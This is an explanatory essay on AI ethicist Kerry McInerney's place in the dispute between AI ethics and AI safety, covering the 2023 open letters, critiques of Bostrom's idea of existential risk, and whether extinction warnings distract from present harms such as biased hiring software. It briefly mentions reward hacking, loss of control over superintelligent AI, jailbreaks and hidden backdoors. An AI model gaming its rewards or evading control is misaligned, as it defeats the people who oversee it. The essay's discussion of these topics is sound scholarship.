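# Kerry McInerney and the divide between AI ethics and AI safety

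## The two communities and McInerney's position

Kerry McInerney is an AI ethicist at the University of Auckland who studies how AI's effects differ by gender and race. The AI ethics research community studies discrimination, exploitation and concentrated power in how companies and governments build and use AI. AI safety is a separate community that works to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially with very capable AI. People in both communities think AI can do serious damage and that its makers need outside checks. They disagree, sometimes bitterly, about which harms to address first, and since 2023 they have argued about this in newspapers and open letters as well as at conferences. McInerney has spoken about the dispute only occasionally, so readers have to infer her position from interviews, podcasts and her research.

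### What the two communities do

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) draws roughly this contrast: AI safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Suppose a bank's lending model turns away too many applicants from one ethnic group. A safety researcher will tend to suspect that the developers set the system a goal that does not quite match what they wanted. An ethics researcher will tend to look at the whole arrangement around the model, including whose records went into it, why the bank wanted it and where a rejected applicant can appeal.

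AI safety and AI ethics have different origins. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people and what might happen if nobody could control them. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, restated that worry as five engineering problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, and how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers ask whether a system treats groups fairly, who is responsible for its mistakes, and whether the people it affects can find out how it reached a decision.

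Their institutions differ too. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. For AI ethics, they used the proceedings of its two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, both of which began in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own, so they extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, much of which appears as preprints. Research that involves the people a system affects appeared almost only in the ethics papers, while attempts to reverse-engineer a model's inner circuits and worries about AI that improves itself appeared almost only in the safety papers. But both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, and ethics researchers now also write about jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

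The two communities argue with each other very little in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% were classed as "disengaged". Only 32 papers openly attacked the other side. Ethics papers did so more often (1.48%) than safety papers (0.34%), but both rates were low, so the dispute is far more prominent in public than in the literature. I would not read the 95.4% as a measure of hostility, or even of neglect.

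Someone who writes about the circuits inside a model has no particular reason to discuss labour conditions, and most specialised fields would probably look much the same.

Individual researchers are harder to sort than papers. Roytburg and Miller mapped who wrote with whom across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers counted as "mixed". The 51% figure is generous, because an author needed to match only one safety keyword and one ethics keyword to count as mixed. The 83.1% figure leaves out preprints, where much safety work appears. Even allowing for these limits, many people clearly work on both kinds of problem, and "AI ethicist" or "AI safety researcher" often describes someone's colleagues and conferences more than their beliefs.

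### The open letters of 2023

The dispute reached a wide public in 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Researchers would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter's stated worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might one day replace humanity. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and the institute now counts 31,810 signatures.

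The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. "Stochastic parrot" describes a system that strings likely words together without understanding them. The paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

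In their full reply, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused the institute of ignoring three harms already under way: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproduce oppression and pollute public information, and power is becoming concentrated among a few people. They blamed this neglect on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions. The four agreed with the letter's signatories that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, but added that academics with money from Silicon Valley should not either. They wanted a say for migrants who face digital border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output. They saw the race to build bigger systems as a series of choices made for profit, which regulation could change.

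The accusation is slightly overstated. The letter's signatories asked about propaganda and called for liability when AI causes harm, but they did not mention exploited data workers or stolen art.

The Future of Life Institute answered the same day. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) listed discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power among the harms of existing systems, and stated that present and future dangers "are not mutually exclusive challenges". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that citing a paper for a sentence implied only that its authors would endorse that sentence. Another cited researcher, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, objected on different grounds. Dori-Hacohen had co-written a paper arguing that AI already in use could worsen existential risks by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war, even without human-level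 intelligence. The paper appeared at AIES, an ethics conference, and fits neither the AI ethics nor the AI safety label.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no policy. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice this concern, and the prominence of the signatories helped a great deal. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, also signed, as did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-authored the study of 3,555 papers.

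Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that governments and industry had to face both immediate risks such as misinformation and the possible threat to human existence. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna disagreed, arguing in Scientific American that August that the real threat was wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that a policy group including Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, held that present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention.

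### McInerney's work

McInerney came to AI from the humanities and social sciences. She held a postdoctoral post in gender and technology at Cambridge, then moved to the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the effects of AI. Some of her earlier work appears under the name Kerry Mackereth. According to the Responsible Investment Association Australasia's *Keynote with Dr Kerry McInerney*, a programme note for a September 2026 talk, she is now a lecturer in Auckland's School of Computer Science and an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre. Older profiles list her Cambridge post as her main one.

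She is also a former research fellow of the AI Now Institute, a policy institute in New York that is critical of large technology companies. Its managing director, Sarah Myers West, was among those who attacked the pause letter. The institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* quotes her as saying that the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". McInerney was a fellow at about that time, but West's remark is not evidence of McInerney's own view. McInerney also had ties to both communities. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kerry McInerney (Nee Mackereth)* describes a project on the global politics of AI that she chaired with Haydn Belfield. The project was part of both the centre's programme on narratives and justice and AI:FAR, its programme on AI futures and responsibility.

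Her closest collaborator is Eleanor Drage, also of the Leverhulme Centre. During the Covid-19 pandemic the two started *The Good Robot*, a podcast on which they ask scholars, activists and engineers what good technology is and what feminism can contribute to it. One episode discusses the pause letter. They edited *Feminist AI* (2023), a collection of academic essays, with Jude Browne and Stephen Cave, and then edited *The Good Robot* (2024), a book that grew out of the podcast. They also wrote a third book, *Reprogram*, which the bookseller Backstory says is about how feminists are changing the rules about "whose voices and experiences matter in AI".

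A feminist and anti-racist analysis of technology starts before any test for bias, with the question of who defined the problem. Take software that ranks job applicants, a kind of product McInerney has studied. If the vendor and the employer decide that the trouble with hiring is that it takes too long, then a fast tool is a success, whatever happens to the applicants. The next questions are who benefits and who is harmed. The employer saves money and the vendor makes a sale. The person harmed may be an applicant who never gets an interview and never learns that software scored the application. A tool could make as many mistakes about men as about women and still do badly on all these questions. Gebru and her colleagues had raised much the same questions about the pause letter when they asked who should take part in decisions about AI.

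Engineers object to this kind of analysis because a demand for justice doesn't show them what to change in a model, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. The objection has some force, since a developer can act quickly on a measured error rate but can do much less with a critique of the labour market. Still, it depends on the remedy being a change to the model. If a right of appeal or a decision not to buy the software would be better, an employer or regulator may need a recommendation that no engineer can implement. McInerney and Drage have also tried to meet engineers partway. Drage explains in *The Good Robot* that the project behind the podcast set out to give the AI industry practical tools.

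### Between "doomers" and optimists

McInerney describes her position in the University of Auckland's *Take 10 with... Kerry McInerney*, a 2026 interview. She says her favourite part of research is trying to puncture "both the positive and negative hype" around AI. She attributes the negative hype to "AI doomers", who tell people that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at almost any task) will end the world, and the positive hype to Silicon Valley optimists, who see endless virtues in new tools. She wants to help people find a way between the two.

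Her reason is more about choice than forecasting. She wants people to feel able to use AI or refuse it, rather than feel that it is inevitable or that someone else has already decided for them. On this account, doom and boosterism share the fault of leaving the listener with nothing to do. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors had made a similar point when they denied that the AI race was on a fixed course.

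McInerney directs most of her criticism in the interview at the large technology companies. She worries about how much power they hold, says she sometimes feels "quite hopeless", and calls their approach to AI "quite broken". She also thinks AI has many good uses, though they are not always profitable. Her new projects are about AI toys, including the ethics of "cute" design for children, and the connections between AI and nuclear technologies.

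The middle McInerney describes lies between alarm and enthusiasm about AI, not between AI ethics and AI safety. A safety researcher who tests models for hidden backdoors need not believe that the world is about to end, and may have no view on the matter. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement while running OpenAI, which suggests that one person can promote both kinds of hype. McInerney's rejection of both "doomers" and optimists therefore doesn't change her distance from AI safety. She remains well within AI ethics. She calls herself an AI ethicist, works on discrimination and published at FAccT in 2025.

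Calling a warning "hype" implies that it overstates the danger, and that claim needs support. McInerney gives no estimate of the danger in the interview, though a staff profile is hardly the place for one. But the people giving the warnings have changed since 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By September, after a series of hacking incidents involving AI, company chiefs were calling for international cooperation to slow AI development. Some of them may have commercial motives, but "doomers" is no longer a good description of the people who are worried.

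Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, described the divide differently that month. In comments collected by Tribe (2026) in *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, Lensen also complained of two polarised views: that AI will make humanity extinct, and that the whole thing is hype. Lensen distrusts the motives of "tech oligarchs" but still wants New Zealand to set up an institute to deal with both existing and existential harms. This middle position includes the concerns of both AI ethics and AI safety, and Lensen considers dismissing catastrophe as hype to be one of the extremes.

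## Whose destruction counts as an existential risk

Warnings about AI and extinction use a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined more than twenty years ago: existential risk. McInerney challenged it in The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode with two humanities scholars who had attacked the idea in their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). She makes her argument in the course of asking questions, and her guests supply some of its steps. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

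1. Bostrom defines existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which is a different thing from any particular people.
2. Colonial famines and genocides did not end intelligent life, so they fall outside the definition.
3. For the peoples who suffered them, those events did threaten existence.
4. Writers on such risks also cast some groups as being in danger and others as the danger. McInerney's examples are white men in Silicon Valley and China.
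5. Anyone who defines the term therefore makes political choices about whose destruction matters.

Most of this is accurate about the definition. How much it counts against the definition, or against AI safety, is harder to say.

### Bostrom's grid and the Bengal famine

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by scope (how many people are at risk) and by intensity (how badly each of them would fare). He added probability as a third measure. The first two give six boxes, with his own examples:

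| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom classes a disaster as endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and as terminal if it kills them or cripples them so badly and irreversibly that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He therefore deliberately excluded genocide, which he counted as local and terminal, along with permanent enslavement. He noted that several "Indian nations" had been annihilated in this way.

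McInerney speaks of famine in the British Empire without naming one. The Bengal famine of 1943, when hunger and disease killed vast numbers of people in a province under British rule, is a reasonable test. Its scope is clearly local, but its intensity depends on whom you count. It was terminal for those who starved, but Bengalis as a people survived and their numbers recovered, which makes it endurable for them in Bostrom's sense. That second reading puts the famine in the same category as a recession. This awkward result comes from having only two grades of intensity. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) redrew the grid with a "crushing" grade that covers death and any permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. The famine fits better there, though its scope is still local.

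Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), in *The existential risk space of climate change*, call a risk existential if it threatens the existence of a subject, which can be a person, a community, a nation state or humanity. They set two thresholds, a threat to survival and a threat to basic needs such as water, food, health and shelter. Damage to well-being alone usually doesn't qualify. The Bengal famine meets both thresholds for a great many people and villages, but probably only the second for Bengalis as a single people. McInerney's complaint that such famines are not understood as "an existential risk to those groups that experienced it" is therefore right for many groups, but it needs to specify which ones.

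Under the wider definition, Huggel and colleagues count the 2021 floods in Germany as existential for some small communities, and Covid-19 could be existential for one elderly patient. Because the word can apply to one patient or the whole species, it conveys little unless writers specify whose existence is at stake. Huggel and colleagues accept this and ask researchers to state the scale each time. In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) ask much the same of their own field, existential risk studies. They would return to the ordinary meaning, a risk to the existence of a given object, and name the object, such as humanity or global industrial society.

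That habit resolves most of the disagreement over the word. Bostrom had already granted that genocide is terminal for its victims, and nobody in the podcast suggests that the famines threatened the human species.

### Intelligence, bodies and earlier apocalypses

McInerney's guests also object to the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" because it mentions neither humans nor animals, and they say Bostrom has a thin, rationalistic idea of intelligence. McInerney cites N. Katherine Hayles, an earlier guest on the podcast, who criticizes the hope that people will shed their mortal bodies and merge with machines. McInerney adds that feminist scholars of science treat having a body as part of being human. The guests argue that bodies have races and genders and live among other species, so nobody can separate intelligence from them and preserve it on its own. McInerney also finds it ironic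 that the upgraded human would need enormous amounts of energy and raw material, for the benefit of a few, while climate change hits the poorest hardest.

This affects what Bostrom counts as a disaster. His list includes "crunches", in which human life continues but never develops into a technologically enhanced "posthumanity". Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that, by his definition, a billion years of sustainable, equitable human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. They suspect that few people would treat the two as morally equivalent, and they are surely right. Bostrom worded his definition broadly because he thinks it might be very good if our descendants changed themselves until they no longer belonged to our species. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that staying human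 would be a catastrophe. The objection weakens the part of his definition about lost potential but has little effect on the part about extinction.

The guests also cite Kyle Powys Whyte, an Indigenous environmental scholar. By their account, Whyte finds it strange that settlers should now fear an apocalypse when Indigenous peoples have been living through one for centuries. Bostrom held that, apart from very rare asteroid or comet strikes, there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, so people have had no practice in managing them. Whyte's point is a useful correction, because there is a long record of particular peoples' worlds being destroyed, and of who destroyed them. But that record is a limited guide to extinction, because colonisation, however terrible, left survivors to remember it and rebuild.

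In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book, Schuster and Woods go further and point out that researchers on existential risk ignore existentialism, the philosophical tradition that starts from lived, embodied experience. Schuster and Woods prefer the existentialism of Simone de Beauvoir on gender and Frantz Fanon on race. They conclude that reducing existential risk makes sense "only in confronting concrete situations of suffering" such as colonialism and racism. The word "only" is too strong, because a system that detects new viruses early protects people whatever its designers think about colonialism. Schuster and Woods themselves admit that existential thought alone will not stop catastrophes.

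McInerney's claim about who gets cast as the threat has less support in the episode. She draws on talk about Covid-19 and AI, and on her own research into anti-Asian racism, including her idea of "Yellow Techno-Peril", but she gives no example from a work on existential risk. Bostrom's first paper provides a partial example. It mainly illustrates nuclear risk with the arsenals of the United States and Russia, so it doesn't present the threat as coming only from outside the West. But it also imagines dangerous nanotechnology reaching "rogue nations", and argues that a powerful state or coalition might have to attack a country that refused controls. In practice, the states strong enough to strike would also decide who was rogue, which gives people in countries that such states once ruled good reason to worry.

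### Whether Bostrom ranks past catastrophes

One defence of Bostrom is that a classification of risks need not rank wrongs. A doctor who calls a disease non-contagious isn't calling it mild. Bostrom himself says that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be "extremely horrible" even if humanity recovered. This defence would be enough if he had offered only the grid.

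A page later, Bostrom lists epidemics, earthquakes and both world wars. He says that these are tragic for the people immediately affected, but that even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He reasons that they have not much changed the total of human suffering or happiness, or settled the long-term fate of the species. In 2013 he added that existential risks are more serious than any other kind of risk of equal probability, and that the Holocaust and the world wars "scarcely register" on a graph of world population.

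He ranks catastrophes by the value lost. He used the graph to argue that death tolls don't capture what is special about an existential catastrophe, which is the loss of the whole future. He was open about his moral assumptions, chiefly that the value of lives adds up and that it makes no difference when people live, though he did not defend them there. His ranking doesn't account for blame, so an asteroid and a deliberate massacre that killed the same people would score the same. It therefore omits much of what makes a colonial famine an outrage, that a government had power over the people who starved and a duty to feed them.

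In a short statement for CAPAS, *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, Schuster calls this treatment of past mass violence "unnecessarily callous", though he agrees with Bostrom that these risks need urgent study. "Callous" seems fair for the sentence about ripples. Its historical claim is also doubtful. Cremer and Kemp regard it as an open question whether a single global catastrophe can change humanity's course, and if that is unknown, we can't say that past catastrophes made no difference.

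### Extinction without longtermism

The ranking rests on the weight that longtermism gives to the far future. Under strong longtermism, the best choice in at least some situations is the one with the best expected effect on the long run. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for a billion years with a billion people on it at any time, which gives at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. On these figures, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, and so more than preventing any famine.

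One can reject this arithmetic and still fear extinction. Extinction would kill every disadvantaged group along with everybody else, and the poorest would probably have the least protection as it unfolded. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born. Concern for people now alive is reason enough to stop an AI company from risking their lives, so I don't think McInerney's criticism of Bostrom weakens the case for AI safety research much.

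Anyone who uses this reply has to treat preventing extinction as one great cause among several, rather than one that overwhelms the rest. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. If we count only the eight billion or so people alive today, that saves eight million lives in expectation, which is comparable to preventing a very large famine. If we count Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup>, it saves ten trillion.

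Bostrom quotes a thought experiment in which Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Someone who cares only about people now alive has to say the opposite, because the first war has already killed nearly all of them. On that view, there is no sharp moral divide between existential catastrophes and lesser ones, and no good reason to call the lesser ones ripples, as Bostrom does. A safety researcher who says "I'm not a longtermist, I just don't want everyone to die" is therefore closer to McInerney than to Bostrom on past catastrophes.

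### Critics within existential risk studies

Some of the sharpest criticism of Bostrom comes from people who study existential risk. Cremer and Kemp call his school the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs: transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, however many people share it. Few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a broader group that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men.

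Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can still be true, but they object to letting a small, well-funded group decide which risks the rest of humanity should take. They want researchers to study how humanity might go extinct separately from which futures are worth having, and they want the public to deliberate about the choices. One of their examples is the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century yet recommended research on how to build advanced AI safely over delaying or stopping it. Someone who did not already want the technology might well have drawn a different conclusion. This criticism is now dated when applied to AI safety in general, because many safety researchers have backed a pause since 2023.

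The field has changed in other ways too. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history whose title comes from Bostrom's remark, Beard and Torres count three waves of research and describe only the first as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. McInerney's guests say that many people now do practical work on future threats without adopting Bostrom's more extreme model.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, distinguishes two routes to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In the conventional, "decisive" route, a superintelligent system causes a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the "accumulative" route, smaller harms, usually classed as ethical or social risks, build up gradually until they pass a critical threshold. Bostrom had a category for slow decline, "whimpers", but he placed it in a posthuman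 civilisation, whereas Kasirzadeh starts from problems that AI ethics researchers already study. It is hard to know where such a threshold lies before a society has crossed it.

Even so, this would not fully satisfy McInerney, who wants to widen the list of victims. Kasirzadeh's accumulative account includes social harms as causes because they can help bring about a catastrophe for everyone. A famine that destroyed one community and led to nothing further would still fall outside that account, whereas Huggel and colleagues would count it.

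In her last question to her guests, McInerney asks why solidarity and collectivity play so small a part in the study of existential risk, and how they might transform it. She says that writers in the field picture humanity's future as that of an undifferentiated mass, yet still put an individual, often male and often white, at its centre. The guests reply that they had heard a well-known scholar of existential risk discuss making volcanoes erupt on command to cool the planet, without mentioning the people who live beside them, many of whom are Indigenous islanders. They say those people should be the first to guide such plans. Their answer does not require anyone to stop studying how to cool the planet or prevent extinction. McInerney, who describes herself in the episode as "adjacent to this field", asks how it could change and does not call for its end.

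## Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Drage and McInerney discussed the pause letter in their 2023 podcast episode *The Future of Life's Call for a Pause on 'Giant AI'*, subtitled "Doomsday or Distraction?" In the episode description, they make four complaints: that calling large language models "foundational" makes them seem inevitable, that talk of an AI "race" is dangerous, that AI's long-term harms get "way more attention" than its immediate ones, and that race and gender shape what counts as an existential risk. They don't argue for these complaints in the description or answer the question in the subtitle. They later uploaded the episode again because they had called Bostrom a founder of the Future of Life Institute, when he only has links to it.

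The complaint about attention is that possible catastrophes get more of it than present harms do. The distraction argument is the stronger claim that present harms get less attention because of the warnings about catastrophe. A newspaper could run three stories about extinction for every one about biased software and still cover biased software more than it did before anyone mentioned extinction.

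### Hiring software as a present harm

McInerney's own research offers an example of the harms she thinks people overlook. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022), which she co-wrote under her earlier surname, Mackereth, examines how companies advertise software that scores job applicants. Drage and Mackereth searched the websites and white papers of three vendors, HireVue, Retorio and myInterview, for the words "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender". The vendors promised that their tools could judge applicants objectively by ignoring race and gender, and that this would give employers a fairer and more diverse workforce. Retorio described its models as "blind to age, gender, or skin color".

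A typical tool uses a recorded interview to rate the applicant on personality traits such as conscientiousness, based on their words and sometimes their face and gestures, and compares the result with the employer's idea of a good employee. Drage and Mackereth object that a programmer cannot simply delete race and gender, because they affect how people speak and present themselves, and how others perceive them. McInerney makes the same point in TechHQ's *New study says AI recruitment tools don't solve interview bias*, saying that the qualities employers look for are already tied to race and gender. If a company's present staff set the standard for "culture fit", the software will favour applicants who resemble them. The software also does nothing about the harassment or unfair pay that drives people out after they are hired.

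There is some evidence that these scores are arbitrary. Drage and Mackereth cite a test of Retorio by journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting. Glasses or a headscarf changed an actor's personality scores, and a bookshelf in the background made another test subject seem much more conscientious. Student developers built a simplified tool of this kind to show the public how it worked. One of them, Euan Ong, explains in AIhub's *Studying AI recruitment tools* (2022) that these models often link personality to irrelevant features of an image, such as its brightness.

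This is enough to show that the advertising was misleading. It doesn't show how many people lost out on jobs, or whether the software treats applicants worse than human recruiters do. Drage and Mackereth deliberately left discriminatory outcomes aside, though they mention a better documented case, a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it discriminated against women. A bookshelf may well sway a human interviewer too, but one interviewer's quirks affect far fewer people than the quirks of a product that many employers buy. A regulator could act on any of these problems without having a view on superintelligence.

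### Public concern

Some people who make the distraction argument think that extinction warnings use up the public's capacity for worry. Others think that the warnings draw money and laws away from present harms, or that AI companies promote them to avoid scrutiny. Any one of these claims could be true even if the others are false. The replies below are to the general argument and don't name McInerney.

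Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues base their argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* on the fact that attention is finite. People also take cues from each other about what to worry about, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. If extinction becomes one of them, surveillance or biased decisions may drop out of the debate.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first and third used American participants (3,000 and 4,800), and the second used 3,000 people, half American and half British. Participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, while a control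 group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines changed the average ratings as follows. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after adjustment.

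| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in how much people thought immediate harms would matter. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051), and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. People in that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

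This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss discrimination or lost jobs. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since Hoes and Gilardi report only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Each participant saw a handful of headlines, so the study can't show much about the effects of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every harm a ten, whereas editors have to choose which stories go on the front page. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary from the safety side, treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue, which goes well beyond the data. Gilardi himself concludes, in a University of Zurich summary of the study, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

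Drawing partly on tests of campaign messages, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, and that people become more concerned about AI when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who fear catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

### Money and regulation

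Catastrophic risks and present harms are more likely to compete for money and parliamentary time than for people's concern. Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that funders have to choose. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, a real threat on which governments spend little because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing. Rules that address one kind of harm can also worsen the other. Limiting the publication of AI models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it could also make models harder to inspect and monopolies harder to prevent.

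Huw Price, a former academic director of the Cambridge centre where McInerney worked, asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them. This is a good answer to the Nature editorial he was criticising, which told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It answers Richards and colleagues less well, because they support some research on extinction and object only to making it a global priority. Their case depends on extinction being very unlikely, but Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5%. If an asteroid posed the same risk, people would want more than a small research budget to deal with it.

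Warnings of catastrophe have reached politicians. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, note that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning to the European Parliament in 2023. The following year the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made large AI companies liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis and his colleagues also mention Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investor Marc Andreessen. This is an odd example, because they call Andreessen an accelerationist, and someone who wants AI to develop faster is not an obvious ally of people who want to pause it.

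Warnings of extinction can influence policy, however, without displacing work on present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, partly because it overlooked the risks of smaller models, but signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues cite earlier research that found steady or growing public interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. This evidence makes a large diversion of resources unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller one, because nobody knows how much money or how many laws AI ethics would have had without the extinction debate. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs.

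Job applicants in the United States lost federal guidance on the use of AI in hiring, but a change of president explains this better than anything in the pause letter. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, told employers that using AI did not reduce their duty to treat applicants fairly. According to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, that guidance disappeared when Donald Trump took office in January 2025, although the laws stayed the same.

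The question is still open for institutions, though less so for individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unsettled. Measuring that effect would take several years of records on grants and legislation, and some way to estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

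### What companies gain from the warnings

Swoboda and colleagues report that Timnit Gebru sees talk of extinction as a diversion tactic used by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made a fuller case in Scientific American. In the summer of 2023, AI executives met President Biden and made what Bender and Hanna call "toothless" voluntary commitments, which alluded to an apocalypse but barely addressed existing harms. Bender and Hanna also accuse company laboratories of supporting these fears with research that outsiders can't check, since OpenAI would not describe the data behind GPT-4. They want policymakers to rely instead on independent research into harms such as the policing of Black and Indigenous families.

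Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, where McInerney was a fellow, took part in a broadcast discussion with Bengio on the same subject. The programme's question, as reproduced by the institute, was whether warnings of an existential threat are valid or distract from the real danger. The warnings could be valid and still distract, since even a well-founded warning can be convenient for a company that would rather not discuss its labour practices.

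Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives in dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played risks down. They add that frightening the public is a risky strategy for a company because it invites regulation, and that many people who signed the extinction statement, including academics, don't share the executives' interests. These points are reasonable, but the comparison with tobacco is imperfect. A cigarette maker gains nothing by warning of cancer, whereas an AI company that warns of superhuman machines is also telling investors how powerful its product may become. Swoboda and colleagues are not entirely disinterested either, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

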